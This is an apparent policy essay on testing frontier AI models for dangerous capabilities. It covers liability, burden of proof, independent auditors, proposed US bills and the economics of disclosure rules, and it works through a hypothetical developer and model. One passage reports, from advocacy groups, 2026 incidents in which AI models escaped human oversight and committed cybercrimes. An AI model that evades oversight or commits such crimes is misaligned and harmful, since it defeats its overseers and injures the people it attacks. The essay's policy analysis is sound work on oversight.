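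Victims can sue only after the harm, and they may not be able to prove their case. They would have to show that the attacker used Heron, which is difficult if anyone can download it and run it without leaving records at Calder. They would also have to show that a better test would have led Calder to hold Heron back or add safeguards. Judges often relax the second requirement when a defendant was clearly careless. But Horvath, who studied lawsuits over medical devices, finds that while they can push manufacturers to produce costly information about risk, courts are making this increasingly unlikely. The threat of damages can also make a company reluctant to test for dangerous capabilities, since its test records may become evidence against it.

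#### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

A company can't lose more than it has. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. Without any of them, the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent. The last two columns of the table below follow from his figures, assuming the company has to pay for any damage, however careful it was.

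| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Average damage to the public | Average loss to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

For society, the comprehensive programme is the best, since an extra $190 million prevents an average of $1.8 billion in damage. But it saves the company only $45 million in expected losses, so a company that cared only about money would buy the basic programme.

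Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a company that takes reasonable care owes no damages. On these figures, it still doesn't work well enough. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the company would gain by buying it, since it would spend an extra $40 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. If the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the company would do better to keep the basic one and risk having to pay damages. Real companies have other reasons to avoid catastrophe, including their reputations and their staff's consciences, but the threat of damages adds little once the possible harm far exceeds their assets.

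Porcaro proposes to treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, where whoever does it pays for any harm, however careful they were. Courts would no longer have to decide how much testing was reasonable, and developers would have a reason to find dangers before they caused costly harm. But the table already assumes this rule, and the company still stops at the basic programme. Porcaro also acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the rule to physical harm and might have to stretch it to cover stolen data.

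The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap was meant to get victims compensated quickly but does not limit the damage an accident can do. The government also licenses and inspects nuclear plants rather than leaving their safety to lawsuits.

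A legislature could instead strengthen liability law. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that failed to take reasonable steps to discover the harm they caused, but doubts that such measures would be enough. Negligence law probably already gives developers much of the incentive to search that a statute would, at least for accidents they can afford to pay for. A statutory duty to search would add most where the damage could bankrupt the company, which is another reason to confine the duty to the most dangerous capabilities.

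### Proof that a model is safe

Some supporters of a duty to search would also require developers to show that their models are safe. The blog post *Shifting the burden of proof* argues for this requirement and says it is a mistake to presume a model safe until independent testers find something wrong. It compares AI with medicine, where the manufacturer of a new drug has to run the trials, report the risks and wait for approval. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration doesn't send out auditors to prove that the drug is dangerous.

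Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. If testers have tested Heron for two weeks and found nothing, Calder can release it under the first approach but not under the second, because finding nothing in two weeks proves very little.

Taken literally, though, the demand is impossible to meet. Nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous capability, because nobody can try every prompt, tool and budget. If Heron failed after 50 million tokens, it might still succeed after 500 million. The post concedes that researchers do not yet have concrete answers about what evidence would be enough, and recommends caution until they do. In practice that could mean releasing nothing. Drug regulators require less. They approve medicines with known side effects, and sometimes discover others years later.

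The Fifth Circuit's rule in the asbestos case is more workable. It made each manufacturer show that "its own conduct was proportionate to the scope of its duty", which a company can prove. Calder would have to produce its test plan, explain why it chose its token limit and show that it followed up signs of progress. It would not have to prove that Heron was harmless. A regulator could reject the search as inadequate without first finding a capability that Calder missed.

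This also seems a fair version of the principle that whoever creates a risk should have to justify it. Calder chose to build Heron and has the testing records. If an outsider had to prove that Calder's search was poor, they would need Calder's help.

### Looking without a bar on release

The comparison with medicine combines two duties that a legislature can separate. A drug company must test its product and keep it off the market until the regulator approves it. A law could, much like the EU's AI Act, require Calder to run a proper test and report the result but leave the release decision to Calder, at least at first.

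Suppose Calder does the longer run, learns that Heron can take over a network, and releases it anyway. The law has not stopped the release, but if Calder has to disclose the finding, companies can strengthen their networks, insurers can raise their prices, and officials can ask what safeguards Calder has added. Anyone attacked using Heron can show that Calder knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan explains that releasing a product can itself be negligent if the remaining risk is unreasonably large, and that deliberately disregarding a known danger can bring punitive damages on top of compensation.

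Much of the opposition to a duty to search, including the worry about licensing, is really opposition to a bar on release. A law that only required developers to test and report would still cost money and could delay a launch until testing was finished, but no official would decide whether a model could be released.

The developer's low costs and its conflict of interest justify requiring it to search, whatever happens next. The argument from permanent harm also supports requiring action on the results, because a test prevents nothing unless somebody acts on what it finds. If Calder found that Heron could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would have met a duty to search and could still put the model on sale the next morning.

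## The case for giving the search to outsiders

Calder wants to sell Heron, yet under a duty to search it would choose Heron's testers, set their deadline and decide when to stop. Under a third view, the developer must therefore still disclose what it knows, but it must also give access to an outsider who gains nothing from the release and who conducts the search. German law similarly puts an official in charge of a criminal investigation.

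In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups made a similar request to the leaders of the US Senate. They cited that summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. The groups called for government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits, because when openness is voluntary, companies decide how much to reveal.

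The case holds even if everyone at Calder is honest. Its testers may believe that 2 million tokens are enough, but an outsider who tests several companies' models would know that rival models kept improving well past that point. AISI, the British government's testing institute, could show how much token limits matter because it had run many models on the same mock network.

### Checking the paperwork and testing the model

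People use the word "audit" for different jobs. An outsider could check whether Calder followed its own safety framework, judge whether the framework is good enough, or find out what Heron can do. Illinois's audits cover only whether a company followed its framework, and an auditor could finish one without prompting Heron. An expert who judged the framework might object to the 2-million-token limit. But somebody has to run Heron past that limit to discover that it can take over a network.

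The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, assigns checks of compliance and adequacy to different outsiders. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, meaning that they reduce catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it.

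A verifier can hardly weigh Heron's risks without knowing what Heron can do, so a careful verifier would want to test it. The bill gives verifiers access to the developer's systems, staff and unredacted records, and verifiers applying for a licence must explain which benchmarks and methods they will use. But the bill defines an assessment as "a review" and does not expressly require tests. One verifier might spend a month running Heron against mock networks, while another might only read Calder's test reports and be persuaded by them. The Commerce Department could prevent this by requiring tests, because the bill directs it to set minimum requirements for assessments.

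### Who the outsiders could be

#### Government evaluators

AISI is a taxpayer-funded government evaluator. It designs its own tests and published its findings on Mythos Preview under its own name. Anthropic could not have replaced it with a more lenient evaluator. But AISI has no legal power to make companies provide their models, so it relies on them to do so voluntarily. Its work on Mythos Preview is good evidence that a government can build a capable testing team, but it doesn't show what happens when a developer refuses.

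The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, and it has no statute of its own, so a later secretary could presumably close it. A June 2026 draft law, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, would have made it permanent. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI's director would have overseen evaluations of American and competing foreign systems.

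The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry, which would have to be built from scratch. It also warns that requiring models to pass an assessment before release will work only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

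#### Licensed private auditors

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the government licenses the verifiers, but each developer picks its own. At least every six months, the verifier must send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any faults, and the verifier has another seven days to say whether the proposed fixes are enough. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

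Supporters think private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than detailed rules can. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this model, argues for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation adds that verifiers let oversight evolve as fast as AI does. This partly answers the worry that a statute would lock in a bad test, because a verifier that learned 2 million tokens were too few could insist on more the following week.

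#### Independent researchers

Universities, charities and grants pay independent researchers, who choose their own questions and publish their own results, often after giving the company time to fix a fault. Many need only an ordinary account. But testing whether a model will help with a weapon looks just like misuse and usually breaks the terms of service, so the company may close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Protected access would stop companies from punishing researchers who test in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues favour a legal safe harbour of this kind. A more ambitious version would give vetted researchers a model before its release, or a copy without its usual safeguards.

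A few hundred curious researchers will try things that no official test plan includes. However, a right to test a model wouldn't oblige them to use it. If none of them happened to be interested in company networks, nobody would test Heron on one. The July FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department in confidence, but it gives researchers no right to test a model.

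### What Washington has done so far

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates Washington's change of mood to the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Until then, the Trump administration had mostly dismissed worries about AI and national security and tried to override state AI safety laws. It has since arranged for the government to test new models, but only with the companies' agreement.

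In August 2026 the White House updated its framework for this voluntary testing and, according to an Axios report, decided not to publish it. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) objects that the public will not learn which companies the framework covers, who the evaluators are, what criteria they use or how they reach their conclusions. Londoño accepts that some details should stay secret because they could help attackers, but sees no such reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model.

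The objection is strong, even for people who want far more regulation than Cato does. An outside search is mainly meant to spare the public from taking the developer's word. If nobody can see who tested Heron or how, the public has to take the government's word as well.

The administration has also turned to private auditors. Six companies signed an accord with the White House in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the end of January they are also to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and to aim for a review by an independent committee of the board. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A promise to hire auditors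 also leaves open whether they will test models or read documents.

#### The bills in Congress

None of the federal proposals is law, and they disagree about who should do the looking.

The July FRONTIER Act would make developers do most of the searching. A developer's framework would have to explain how the company assesses each model for dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, whereas California's law sets none. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this provision. The bill went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

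Trahan has since revised the bill, so far without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two other proposals and calls it the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The new version no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it still relies on private verifiers.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also leaves evaluation to private verifiers, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A few months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

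The SAFE AI Act would put government employees there instead. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a draft text two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself", and Maloy, the only Republican of the three, says companies should be able to show they have done their homework. According to Hashim and colleagues, the evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally, and models would have to meet government standards. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

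The oldest of these proposals, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would also give the search to the state, through a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing for a vote on AI legislation, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

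Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises from Politico's account. Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. After safety advocates made similar complaints, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

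| Proposal | Who must look | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The developer, under federal minimum requirements; for the largest, a verifier judges whether its work is adequate | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers, with no binding federal safety standards | The federal government, if a model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The federal government, by refusing approval |
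| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Department of Energy | Release has to wait for the government's test |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Private evaluators registered with the government | The federal government, for imminent risks above a high threshold |

### When the company pays its own examiner

An auditor who depends on Calder's fees has a reason to please Calder. The July FRONTIER Act forbids the compliance auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the result. Anthropic's draft has a similar rule on payment. But these rules don't stop Calder from hiring a different auditor next year. There are only about five very large clients, so a private verifier that lost one would lose a big share of the market.

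Evidence from another industry suggests that this danger is real. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a different system. Some factories received a randomly assigned auditor, a central fund paid that auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

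The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of random assignment. A reading from a chimney is also easier to recheck than a judgement that a model is safe enough. Still, a legislature could copy the whole arrangement by having the Commerce Department assign verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from a levy on the industry.

The July bill relies instead on the threat of losing a licence. The department must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had spotted the fault and the developer ignored its advice. The bill also requires an annual report to Congress on the verifiers' independence. But it protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could sue only over death or serious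 physical injury.

Few firms might take the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But a verifier that missed Heron's ability through carelessness would owe the victims nothing, which is hard to reconcile with Freedman's hope that verifiers will be held accountable for real-world outcomes. Government evaluators don't depend on the developer's fees, which is a good argument for using them at least to recheck some of the private verifiers' work.

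### Too few testers and too little time

Few people can test a model for dangerous biology or hacking skills, and developers want to hire them too. The July FRONTIER Act allows for this shortage by not requiring the largest developers to retain a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one with room for a client. If no organisation qualified, that duty would never begin, which could defeat the Act's purpose.

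The shortage is less serious if the law covers only a handful of companies, and verifiers may subcontract specialised work, so one biology laboratory could serve all of them. A government institute could also pool its experts. AISI compared developers' models without needing a separate team for each developer.

Giving outside evaluators enough time is harder. An evaluator who gets Heron a week before its launch may have to cut the tests short, as Calder did. A report every six months could also miss a model that appeared and spread in between. The July bill addresses some of this by requiring continuous access. A verifier must report any new capability that undermines its earlier conclusions within seven days of learning of it, and the department can order an extra assessment at any time. Evaluators who worked inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would see a model while it was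 still in training, without having to wait for an invitation.

### Secrets and politics

Each outsider given access to a model is another person who might leak it or have a laptop stolen. Industry critics of the June draft objected to its data-sharing requirements and its audits. The usual remedy is to make testers work on the company's premises, and the July bill lets developers restrict what compliance auditors copy or take away. Such limits barely hinder someone reading test logs, but they could severely hamper a search if, for example, they kept the tester from using specialised software. The bill therefore requires security rules for verifiers to be narrow and any serious limit on their access to appear in the report.

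A government evaluator has interests of its own. Security agencies may want to use a model's hacking skills, and officials may wish to favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one. Londoño argues that secret criteria invite suspicion of cronyism when the White House approves a model, and of bias against the developer when it acts against one, as it did when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Outsiders can't rule out favouritism without seeing the criteria, though suspicion alone doesn't prove it.

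Published criteria would help, and so would separating the people who test from the people who decide. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a private verifier reports the danger, and the Commerce Secretary must justify any order to suspend a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer can challenge it at a hearing and then in federal court. Verifiers could still face political pressure, because an appointee of the secretary grants and revokes their licences. The bill limits that power by requiring specific findings and providing for expert advisory panels.

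### Working with what the developer provides

An outsider can test only the version of a model that it receives. The test could miss much of Heron's hacking ability if the copy provided refuses to discuss hacking, and if Calder trains Heron further after the test, the result applies to a version that customers will never use. The outsider may also need weeks to learn how Calder's engineers get the best results from Heron.

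Even after a successful outside search, the developer may keep the best evidence from the public, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

A law can reduce this dependence by naming what the developer must hand over: the final version of the model, a version with minimal safeguards, the developer's test logs and its best methods for eliciting capabilities. The FRONTIER Act's general right to "systems" and "personnel" might cover all of these, but a developer could dispute each one while the launch date approached.

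Calder will also have no good methods to hand over unless someone there has tried to get Heron to perform at its best. That is a strong reason to add an outside search to the developer's own rather than replace the developer's search. If Calder had already run Heron for 50 million tokens, outsiders could repeat a sample of those runs and spend the rest of their time on attacks Calder had not thought of.

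## Whether a disclosure rule discourages developers from looking

Outside testers benefit from Calder's own testing, but a law that requires Calder to report every dangerous capability it finds gives it a reason to test less, because it has nothing to report if it runs no tests. Choosing not to learn something because knowing it would bring duties, costs or blame is called strategic ignorance. If disclosure rules encourage this, developers could discover fewer dangerous capabilities under a law meant to expose them.

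Since the 1980s, economists have analysed how disclosure rules might discourage companies from looking for dangers, mostly in ordinary products. Their models explain how this could happen, but there is less evidence that it does.

### What customers make of silence

In the simplest theory, nobody needs a disclosure law. Suppose ten companies all know how safe their products are and can prove it for free. The company with the safest product publishes its results to stand out. Customers then think a little worse of the other nine, so the next safest publishes too, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this "unravelling". In Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), buyers assume the worst of a seller who doesn't disclose everything.

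*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the conditions this result needs, several of which often fail. One is that customers must notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it, yet restaurants have not usually shown diners their hygiene reports until a law made them. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this condition in a laboratory game where one player could reveal private information to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their guesses.

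The theory also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, were among the first to ask what happens if a seller can choose whether to find out. A seller who would have to publish a bad result may prefer not to test. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

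#### How "we did not test" becomes a good excuse

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a company that does not know the average harm *h* its product will do but can pay to find out. Customers know the average harm across all products, E(*h*), but can't see whether a particular company has tested.

If disclosure is voluntary, a company that gets a good result publishes it and one that gets a bad result keeps quiet. The silent companies are therefore a mixture of those that never tested and those with something to hide. If *q* is the share of silent companies that never tested, customers will expect a silent company's product to do this much harm:

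E(*h* | silence) = *q* × E(*h*) + (1 − *q*) × (average harm among companies hiding a bad result)

Companies with something to hide have worse products than average, so this figure is always higher than E(*h*), and customers are right to find silence suspicious. But their suspicion is limited because some silent companies really don't know, and a company with bad news can pass for one of them.

Suppose the law requires companies to publish whatever they find, and the state can usually catch those that don't. If a company publishes nothing, customers will then believe it did not test, which gives it a credible excuse for its silence. They no longer suspect it of hiding anything, so they expect only the average harm.

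Invented figures show how this affects the decision to test. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the company's profit, in millions of dollars, depends on what customers believe:

| | Voluntary disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The test shows that the product is safe | 25 | 25 |
| The test shows that it is dangerous | 5 (the company stays silent) | 1 (it has to publish) |
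| Average profit with a test | 15 | 13 |
| Profit without a test | 5 (customers are suspicious) | 9 (customers assume average risk) |
| Gain from testing, before paying for the test | 10 | 4 |

A company whose test costs $6 million would run it if disclosure were voluntary but skip it if disclosure were mandatory, because having to disclose a bad result makes finding one more expensive.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes good use of what companies know, but voluntary disclosure leads them to learn more. The extra testing is a weak argument for voluntary disclosure of dangerous capabilities, however, because companies withhold the bad results, which are the ones a legislature most wants to see. Customers therefore benefit from the extra tests only when the results are good.

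Polinsky and Shavell also find that a duty to disclose would not have this drawback if the government could perfectly control how much companies test, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this well. They cite American rules that require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and to test mattresses against a flame for 30 minutes but no longer. Calder's 2-million-token limit is similar. Still, a manufacturer that tests its brakes only for a 150-pound rider learns more than one that never tests them.

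#### Companies that already suspect something

Earlier work was more favorable to mandatory disclosure. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that sellers investigate too much when disclosure is voluntary, because they can publish good news and hide the rest, and that requiring disclosure is socially desirable.

Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that this conclusion depends on the seller and the buyer starting with the same information. They give the example of a woman who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects there is water under the foundations. If she must disclose any surveyor's report, she may prefer to sell without one and let buyers assume that her house is like any other. An owner whose house is probably dry has the opposite incentive and may pay for a survey that nobody needs, just so that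 buyers don't assume the house is wet. When early discovery would allow repairs, mandatory disclosure can therefore lead owners to survey the wrong houses.

If Calder's logs show that Heron was still making progress when the testers stopped, Calder is in the same position as the woman with the damp house. It has the strongest reason to run a longer test and the most to lose from running one. Developers whose models stalled at the first step can run longer tests without much fear of what they will find.

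Bar-Gill and Porat also find that no rule is always best, and they suggest a compromise in which sellers disclose only after the sale. This preserves more of the seller's incentive to investigate and still gives the buyer time to make repairs. For a downloadable model, disclosure at that point would come too late.

Heavier penalties for withholding do not necessarily help either. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, models a seller who owes the buyer damages for hiding what he knew, and finds that the seller discloses less often as the damages rise. One explanation is that buyers will pay more for something sold without disclosure if they can expect compensation. This result may not apply to AI, because the people harmed by a model are often not the ones who bought it.

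All of these models are weaker as descriptions of AI developers because a dangerous capability can harm people who aren't customers. A firm that wants Heron to write its accounting software may not care whether Heron could also help a stranger attack a hospital. Polinsky and Shavell find that the choice of disclosure rule stops mattering if companies always pay for the harm they cause, because customers then know they will be compensated. But a developer that causes a catastrophe can't pay for all of it, and strangers can't put pressure on the developer by refusing to buy. For Calder, the main drawback of finding a dangerous capability would probably be the work and delay that follow, not the reaction of its customers.

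### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20 percent chance that Heron has a certain dangerous capability. A test costs $5 million and always finds the capability if present. If the capability is found, Calder must make fixes that cost $300 million and remove the danger. If the capability exists but nobody finds it, there is a 10 percent chance that it causes $10 billion of harm, of which Calder would pay only $1 billion before running out of money.

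If Calder tests, its average cost is 5 + 0.2 × 300 = 65. If it doesn't, its average cost is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20, while the average cost to society is 0.2 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 200. Calder therefore chooses not to test, even though society would be much better off if it did.

Calder's incentive not to test grows as the dangerous capability becomes more likely. Not testing saves it 45 when the chance of the capability is 20 percent. When the chance is 60 percent, not testing saves it 125, because testing costs 185 on average and not testing costs 60. Yet for society, the test is worth running once the chance exceeds about 0.7 percent.

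#### How much of this the disclosure rule causes

Most of Calder's reluctance to test would remain without the duty to disclose. Suppose Calder could test in secret. If it found the capability, it could spend 300 on fixes or accept a 10 percent chance of paying 1,000. Accepting the risk costs 100 on average, so Calder would not fix the problem. A secret test would therefore cost Calder 25 in total, 5 for the test and 20 for the risk, which is slightly more than not testing.

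The disclosure rule can affect whether Calder tests if testing benefits it in other ways, such as by guiding its research. If that benefit is between 5 and 45, Calder would test if it could keep the results secret, but not if it had to disclose them. If the benefit is above 45, it would test whether or not it had to disclose them.

Even in the middle range, the public loses less than one might think, because the rule discourages tests whose bad results Calder would have kept to itself without fixing anything. The public loses only if Calder would instead have acted on the secret finding, for example by adding a cheap safeguard that cut its own risk by more than the safeguard cost. That is quite plausible, because engineers who know about a danger often do something about it, even when a fix isn't financially worthwhile.

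#### Presuming that an untested model is dangerous

A legislature could change the result with a law that presumes an untested model has the capability and requires the developer to carry out the fixes. Not testing would then cost Calder 300, while testing would still cost 65, so Calder would test. It would do so as long as the chance of danger was below about 98 percent. Above that, it would skip the test and go straight to the fixes, which would do no harm.

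Anthropic did something similar voluntarily when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them.

In this example, a fine for not testing would also work if it exceeded 45, or 180 if inspectors caught only one offender in four. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not change the outcome. The presumption has the advantage that nobody needs to work out the right fine, because the cost of the fixes serves as the penalty.

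The weak point of a presumption against untested models is the quality of the test. If a token exercise costing 1 could lift the presumption, Calder would run it, find nothing, and carry the same risk as before. Its average cost would be 21, far below the 65 for a real test. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) studied sellers who choose their own tests. They found that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that raising the standard for certification could produce better information while reducing wasteful spending on tests. The presumption therefore needs a minimum standard for the test, or developers will mostly run token tests to get certified.

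### Untested chemicals

The chemical industry has the longest record under a law that requires companies to disclose risks but does not require much searching for them. Under section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. The section does not require the company to seek such information.

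A similar rule applied to new chemicals. Manufacturers had to notify the EPA before starting production and hand over any test data they already had. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent of these notices included health or safety test data.

Older chemicals were in much the same state. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, draws on a 1984 study by the National Research Council, which estimated how much anyone knew about several classes of substance:

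| Type of substance | Estimated number | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their ingredients | 1,815 | 25% |
| Pesticides and their ingredients | 3,350 | 38% |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 56% |
| Other chemicals in commerce | 48,523 | about 80% |

The Council found considerably more testing of drugs and pesticides, which generally had to be tested and officially approved before sale. Among other chemicals, those that companies made in large quantities were no better tested than the rest, although more people would have come into contact with them. Over 30 percent of the existing studies of those chemicals were inadequate. In 1998 the EPA found no basic toxicity data for 43 percent of the chemicals that companies produced or imported in the largest volumes, and a full basic set for only 7 percent.

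These figures show that a duty to disclose does not by itself make companies test, but they are much weaker evidence that the duty made companies test less. Many of the chemicals were on sale long before 1976, and testing a chemical for two important kinds of harm cost $300,000 to $700,000 in 1982. Drugs and pesticides are also meant to act on living things, so their makers had other reasons to study them.

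Wagner puts much of the blame on the courts. Someone who develops cancer decades after working with a chemical has to show that the chemical can cause cancer, which usually takes scientific research. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but if it finds a danger, the victim's lawyers can use the results. If it does no research, the victim will probably lose. Courts also did not reliably protect manufacturers that had exemplary testing programmes. The "should have known" standard is meant to stop manufacturers from benefiting by not testing, but it helps only victims who can first show what harmed them.

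An AI developer would get less protection from not knowing about a danger than a company whose product's harms take twenty years of studies to establish. It would be obvious that a ransomware attack had shut down a hospital, although the victims would still have to trace the attack to a particular model.

Wagner also describes a more innocent cause of ignorance. Companies split the design of a product among many departments, and managers may assume that somebody else has done the safety tests. Changing the penalties for what a company knows would do little in that case, because no one chose to be ignorant, but a duty to test would at least make someone check.

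#### Findings that stayed in the files

Section 8(e) did not reliably get companies to report what they already knew, either. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties to companies that went through their files for results they should have reported, and they sent in more than 10,000.

A company may respond to a disclosure rule by testing less, but it may also test as before and hide the results. In 1981 DuPont learned that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby, and it kept this quiet for about two decades. The EPA later accused it of failing to report this and other findings. DuPont settled in 2005 without admitting liability, paying a $10.25 million penalty and spending another $6.25 million on environmental projects. Without inspections, a duty to search would do nothing about hidden results.

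#### No data, no market

The European Union took the opposite approach in its REACH regulation, which came into force in 2007. Its "No data, no market" article forbids companies to make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year unless they have registered it and supplied safety data. Larger quantities require more data. By the last main deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

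When the European Chemicals Agency checked 286 chemical registrations in 2018, it found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of them. The agency picks registrations in which it expects to find gaps, so the share across all registrations was probably lower. Companies also often relied on data from a similar substance instead of testing their own, which the rules allow if the comparison is sound. In 2019 the agency and the European Commission agreed to check many more registrations.

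This is roughly what the worked example predicts. Companies that can't sell without data produce it, though some produce as little as they can get away with. But the Europeans ended up with files that an official could read and reject, whereas most American chemicals had had no file.

American law has since moved some way in the same direction and is now close to a presumption against untested chemicals. Since 2016 the EPA has had to reach its own conclusion about each new chemical before manufacture begins. If it lacks the information to judge, it must restrict the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk.

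In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) proposes that courts change liability rules so that companies have to investigate what they have deliberately left unknown, as well as disclose what they know.

### A box for "no knowledge"

Lead can damage children's brains, so in 1992 Congress passed a law requiring sellers and landlords of most American homes built before 1978 to disclose any lead paint they know of and hand over any reports on it. The law does not require them to test for it. The standard form has one box for owners who know of lead paint and another for those who have "no knowledge" of it.

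An owner who pays for an inspection and gets bad news can no longer tick the second box. The owner must give the report to every later buyer or tenant, who may then ask for a lower price or go elsewhere. An owner who never orders an inspection can truthfully tick the box and avoid all this. It is hard to know how many owners reason this way, because the form looks the same whether they avoided the test or never thought of it.

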